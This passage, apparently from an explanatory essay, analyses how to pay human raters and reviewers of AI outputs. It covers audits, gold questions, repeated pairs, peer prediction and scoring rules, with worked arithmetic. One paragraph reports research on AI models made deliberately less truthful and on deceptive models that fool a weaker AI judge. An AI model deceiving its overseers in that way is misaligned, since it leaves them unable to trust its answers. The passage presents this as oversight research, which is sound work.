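At an audit rate of 10%, a reviewer who is 70% sure that an answer gives dangerous advice earns more on average by not flagging it, even though the company would probably want to hear about it. Auditors' mistakes discourage flagging further. If they wrongly reject one in ten of the true flags they check, even a reviewer who is always right loses an average of 10 cents per flag to penalties, half of what the flag pays.

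The company also has to be able to collect the penalty. If it can only withhold the 20 cents, the worker loses nothing when a false flag is caught and profits from every one that isn't audited. Someone who sends 1,000 false flags stands to earn $200. A 2% audit would find about 20 of them and produce $200 in penalties, but the company collects nothing if it has already paid the worker and the worker closes the account. Holding back pay until after the audit solves part of this problem. It works best on people with a lot of unpaid earnings or a good reputation to protect, and worst on newcomers.

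A deposit gives newcomers something to lose. Stenberg rejected the idea for curl as hostile to an open project. For paid reviewers, a $10 deposit is 40 minutes' pay at the median wage of $15 an hour in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, and it may be a day's pay in a poorer country, so it may keep out people who are short of cash rather than careless. Workers also have to trust a company that profits whenever it finds fault with their work, so someone independent should hold the money and hear appeals.

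The company can reward people for passing an audit instead of penalizing them for failing one. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) discusses this approach for courses in which students grade one another. A teaching assistant regrades a random sample, and students earn a reward for matching the assistant's grades on that sample and a fixed reward for everything else. Two of the three researchers had earlier introduced such a system and reported that it worked well over three years of a large class.

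Suppose careful reading raises a rater's chance of agreeing with an expert from 60% to 90%, and the rater values the extra effort at 30 cents. If experts check one comparison in ten, the reward for a match must be at least $10 to make the effort worthwhile, because a 10% chance of being checked times a 30-point gain in agreement times $10 is 30 cents. Raters don't need savings to take part, but the company pays an average of 90 cents per comparison in rewards, on top of the cost of the experts.

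### Gold questions

Gold questions are questions the company has already settled the answer to before raters see them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that a gold question should have a clear answer and look like all the others. If careful people would split evenly over it, you can't tell from a wrong answer whether a rater was careless. If it stands out, raters can save their effort for it.

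They tested the second point on 90 Prolific workers, who each chose the safer answer in nine comparisons, two of which were gold questions. Half the workers saw gold questions that looked ordinary, while the rest saw the same two questions with an instruction to pick a particular answer. Anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the basic payment.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven, passed both | Accuracy on the other seven, failed at least one |
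|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated careful from careless raters somewhat better. But each of the other seven questions counted for 14 percentage points, so even the larger gap is less than one answer per person. The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful, because everyone was eligible for it.

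Two gold questions are too few to base pay on, since a rater who guesses will get both right a quarter of the time. With ten questions and a pass mark of nine, a guesser passes about 1% of the time, but a good rater who is right 90% of the time on average still fails about 26% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred gold questions.

To find that many, they use an existing reward model to pick the comparisons it predicts with most confidence. On most of the six public datasets tested, the model's predictions for the most confident tenth matched the recorded preferences more than 90% of the time, and experts could then remove doubtful cases. This takes little effort, but it selects easy questions, which a rater who skims may also get right. If the reward model has learned to score long answers higher, some of the questions it picks will also reward raters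 who favour long answers.

### Asking the same person twice

Checking a rater against an expert works badly when the two answers are close in quality. Suppose 60% of careful people would prefer answer A. A careful rater and an expert will then agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% expected if the rater tossed a coin. *How Humans Help LLMs*, which shares four authors with the paper on gold questions, estimates that on three of four public datasets an expert would have to check at least 100 to 500 comparisons to judge one rater with reasonable confidence. For a rater who makes 1,000 comparisons a week, the expert would have to repeat at least a tenth to a half of a week's work.

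The paper instead proposes showing raters some pairs twice. Suppose a rater works carefully on a share η of the pairs and guesses on the rest, and δ is how often even careful work ends in a guess the second time. The two verdicts then match with probability

½ + η(1 − δ)/2.

If δ is 0.1, a rater who is careful 95% of the time should match about 93% of the time, and one who is careful 80% of the time should match 86%. With 100 repeated pairs, chance typically shifts a rater's match rate by about three points, so the company can begin to tell the two apart without an expert.

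However, the formula treats careless ratings as random. A rater who always picks the longer answer will match their earlier choice every time and score higher than an honest rater who changes their mind about a close pair. Someone who pastes both answers into the same chatbot each time, or who remembers their first verdict, may also score higher. A bonus for consistency could therefore encourage the shared habits that do the most damage to a reward model.

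Both papers also cover how a company should turn such scores into pay. One contract adds a fixed bonus for passing a test, and the other raises pay in proportion to the average score. The papers compare each contract with an ideal in which the company can see exactly how carefully people work. As the number of checked items n grows, the company's shortfall from that ideal shrinks in line with 1/√(n log n) under the fixed bonus and 1/n under proportional pay. Going from 50 to 200 checked items would cut the shortfall by about 57% under the fixed bonus and 75% under proportional pay.

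The fixed bonus does worse because people aim just above the pass mark. The more reliable the test, the closer to the mark they can safely work. The fixed bonus does give the company clearer control over the standard of work, as Liu and colleagues note. These are mathematical results for large numbers of checks, and neither paper compares the two contracts on real workers.

### Paying for agreement beyond chance

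Peer prediction needs no experts or known answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, developed a version for yes-or-no judgements because they considered random checks too wasteful at the scale needed. Paying people whenever they agree would fail, because they could always agree by calling every output harmless. Dasgupta and Ghosh therefore subtract the agreement expected anyway when calculating pay.

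Suppose Ana and Ben both judge output 1, only Ana judges output 2, and only Ben judges output 3. In the simplest version of the rule, Ana gains a point if their verdicts on output 1 match. She loses a point if her verdict on output 2 matches Ben's on output 3, because they have no common reason to agree about two different outputs. If both call everything harmless, she gains one point and loses one, for a net score of zero.

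Now suppose that half of all outputs are harmful and that careful raters are right 90% of the time. Ana and Ben's ratings of the shared output match 82% of the time, either because both are right (81%) or because both are wrong (1%). Their ratings of different outputs match 50% of the time. Ana's average score is therefore 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32, and it falls to zero if she guesses. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, careful and honest work by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by being the only one to change their behavior, and no other equilibrium pays anyone more.

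The incentive is weaker when problems are rare. If only 2% of outputs are harmful, careful raters still agree on a shared output 82% of the time, but they also agree on different outputs 79.5% of the time because they call most things harmless, so the average score falls to 0.025. To pay an average of 32 cents per output, the company would have to pay nearly $13 per point, and Ana could gain or lose that much on one output through luck.

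### When everyone picks the longer answer

Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters can observe only the evidence the employer wants about an item. Gao and colleagues object that people can also see cues that take little effort to check, such as length, formatting and grammatical errors. They prove that if raters can coordinate on such cues, no method can guarantee that honest work pays best if it uses only the raters' reports and needs no advance knowledge of how those reports are related.

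The comparison of AI answers shows how this happens. Suppose the better answer is equally likely to appear first or second, careful raters pick it 90% of the time, and the longer answer is better 60% of the time. If the careful raters' mistakes have nothing to do with length, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives these average scores:

| How the rater chooses | Scored against a careful rater | Scored against a rater who picks the longer answer | Scored against an expert who is always right |
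|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Picks the longer answer | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

If everyone else reads carefully, a rater earns more by doing the same. But if everyone judges by length, they each earn 0.50 instead of 0.32 and skip the reading. This can happen without a conspiracy, because each rater only has to guess that the others are in a hurry too.

The company could sometimes use an expert in place of the other rater. In this example, if all the other raters went by length, experts would have to check more than 58% of the comparisons before careful reading paid better. If the company dropped peer prediction and paid a flat rate for unchecked comparisons, then with the $10 reward from the earlier example, checking 10% would be enough. This agrees with Gao and colleagues' more general result that simple random checks can achieve stronger guarantees than a large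 set of peer-prediction methods, with fewer expert verdicts.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which participants reported truthfully and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Raters who never meet and do a few tasks each may not collude in this way, but people who rate AI answers for months and compare notes on forums have much more opportunity to do so.

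### When the minority is right

Paying raters simply for agreeing with each other also discourages those who expect to be outvoted from speaking up, as the rater scores on Community Notes can. If only 30% of raters would flag a subtle drug dose error in an answer, a rater who notices it but expects to be in the minority is more likely to be paid for not flagging it.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule is kinder to a rater who spots the error. A flag makes agreement on this answer more likely or less likely, but it also changes the deduction on another answer, which depends on how often people flag things in general. If q is the chance that the other rater flags this answer, and h is how often that rater flags answers overall, flagging instead of staying silent changes the expected score by

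2(q − h).

If raters flag 12% of answers overall, flagging the wrong dose gains 0.36 points, even though most raters will disagree. But if only 5% of raters would notice the error, flagging it loses 0.14 points, because the rule rewards a minority for flagging an answer only when their share of raters is above the overall flag rate of 12%.

This protection disappears when raters choose between two answers, because each answer wins about half the time overall, so h is about 50%. A rater who correctly prefers an answer that only 30% of others would choose can expect to earn 0.40 less by saying so than by choosing the other answer.

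Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) deals with minorities more directly. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The score for an answer is

ln(actual share who gave it / typical predicted share),

where the typical share is a geometric average of the predictions. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. If 30% of raters flag the wrong dose when the typical prediction was 10%, each flag scores ln(3), or about 1.1. Those who called the answer safe score about −0.25 if the typical prediction for "safe" was 90%. An unpopular answer can therefore win if it is more popular than people expected.

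Raters also earn nothing when they all agree and all predict that agreement. If they all pick the longer answer and predict that everyone else will, the score is ln(1), which is zero. Honest work should do better on average, but a rater who starts reading carefully while the others judge by length has little to gain. Gut impressions that vary from person to person, such as which answer sounds more professional, can also pass for considered opinions.

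The method is also poorly suited to ordinary rating work. Dasgupta and Ghosh note that its guarantee holds only as the number of people judging each item grows without limit, whereas developers often use about three per pair. A later version works with small groups, but people can earn its highest possible reward by all giving the same answer without looking.

### New versions for AI feedback

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) adapts peer prediction to the comparisons that train reward models. Each person compares one pair of answers and receives a bonus or a penalty that depends on how two other people judged related pairs. The method relies on preferences being consistent across pairs. For example, if answer A is better than B, A should beat a third answer at least as often as B does.

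Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, propose a simpler pay rule for raters who rank several answers. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and the rater earns money for each pair that another rater put in the same order. They prove that honest ranking is best if, for each pair, a rater's honest order is more likely than not to match another rater's, even after accounting for everything else the rater has noticed.

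That condition is plausible for answers that look alike at first. It fails for a rater who knows that most people will prefer the longer answer to the correct one. The claim that honest ranking also pays better than any joint strategy depends on raters having no outside way to label the answers and coordinate on those labels, but length and layout give them one. Chen and colleagues tested the method on simulated rankings and on a dataset of people's sushi preferences. These tests show how well payments track the quality of a ranking, but not how paid raters would behave.

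Raters' attitude to risk also matters. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) points out that most guarantees that honesty is the best strategy assume people care only about their average score. A company that pays a bonus above a certain score breaks that assumption, because a rater just below that score may gain by gambling. The paper offers a method for yes-or-no questions under which honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as dishonesty would. The method for rankings has the same property.

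Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to score AI models instead of paying people. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, called the expert, predicts one model's answer before and after seeing another's. The model whose answer the expert has just seen earns

log(probability after) − log(probability before).

If the expert's probability for the answer actually given rises from 50% to 80%, the score is about 0.47. Qiu and colleagues used such scores to train an 8-billion-parameter model that had been deliberately made less truthful. The model recovered most of the lost truthfulness, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. An AI judge that simply rated the answers did worse than guessing when deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size.

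This is encouraging for developers who can't check a strong model's answers themselves. The proof assumes that the models share expectations about one another's answers, or that the developer uses a large and varied group of them. Models with similar training data may share a false belief. One model's wrong answer then helps the expert predict another's and can earn a good score.

### Paying for a stated probability

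Most of these schemes force people to say yes or no. A company could instead ask how likely an output is to be harmful and pay according to a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people earn the most on average by stating what they really believe. One such rule pays

$1 × (1 − (s − x)²),

where s is the stated probability and x is 1 if the output proves harmful and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a reviewer believes an output has a 30% chance of being harmful. Reporting 30% earns 51 cents if the output is harmful and 91 cents if it isn't, for an average of 79 cents. Reporting 0% averages 70 cents, and reporting 100% averages 30 cents, so the reviewer has no reason to hide the suspicion or inflate it. The company can then set its own threshold for each kind of harm. For example, it might investigate every output with a 30% chance of helping someone with a weapon but ignore one with a 30%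 chance of being rude.

Someone still has to determine the truth, at least for a random sample. The rule is also much better at getting reviewers to report honestly than at getting them to read carefully. If 2% of outputs are harmful, a reviewer who reads nothing and always reports a 2% chance of harm averages 98 cents, while a perfect reviewer earns a dollar. If careful reading takes effort worth 50 cents, the payment would have to be about $26 per scored output to make even perfect reading worthwhile. The company could strengthen the incentive by planting more harmful outputs, but reviewers would then learn to expect more harm than ordinary traffic contains.

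People who dislike risk may also give answers closer to 50% than their true estimates, because stating exactly 50% earns 75 cents whatever happens. The reviewer in the example would lose only four cents on average by stating 50%.

### Paying for time and separating the checker

All these rules depend on good checks, and a company that can't afford them may do better to pay for time, which gave the best precision in the planet experiment. The risk is that people may do very little. Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiment offers indirect evidence about this. They told some workers that finding a single typo would earn them the basic payment, and planted the first one before the third line. These workers found 1.5 fewer typos on average than people without that guarantee. But when workers could also earn the accuracy bonus, the guarantee made no clear difference. That suggests combining a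 secure wage with a bonus for good work, although the experiment didn't test hourly pay.

The company can also have one person search for flaws and another decide which findings are real. The searcher earns a wage, perhaps with a bonus for confirmed findings, and the verifier has no stake in the result. Nie and colleagues used separate checkers, who rejected about half of the claimed successes. It is reasonable to infer that separate roles help, but the study did not test this because it had no comparison without checkers.

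The verifier's independence matters as much as the separation. Weibo's staff decided whether supervisors' reports were valid while the government was pressing Weibo to delete more, which gave them a reason to confirm reports. A company that runs a bug bounty is tempted to reject them, because it pays for each one it confirms. An outside verifier on a fixed wage has less reason to favor either decision.

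Verifiers can skim too, and a simple accuracy target won't stop them. If 15% of reports are valid, a verifier who rejects everything without reading is right 85% of the time. The company can instead plant equal numbers of reports it knows to be valid and invalid, and judge verifiers on those, so that rejecting everything scores only 50%.

A company can also use planted flaws to check whether a searcher on an hourly wage is working. Suppose it hides 20 known flaws in a week's material and expects a diligent searcher to find 70% of them. A diligent searcher would find fewer than ten in only about one week in 60. Someone who reads half of the material would find ten or more in about one week in eight, so the company should look at several weeks' results before it decides whether anyone is idling.
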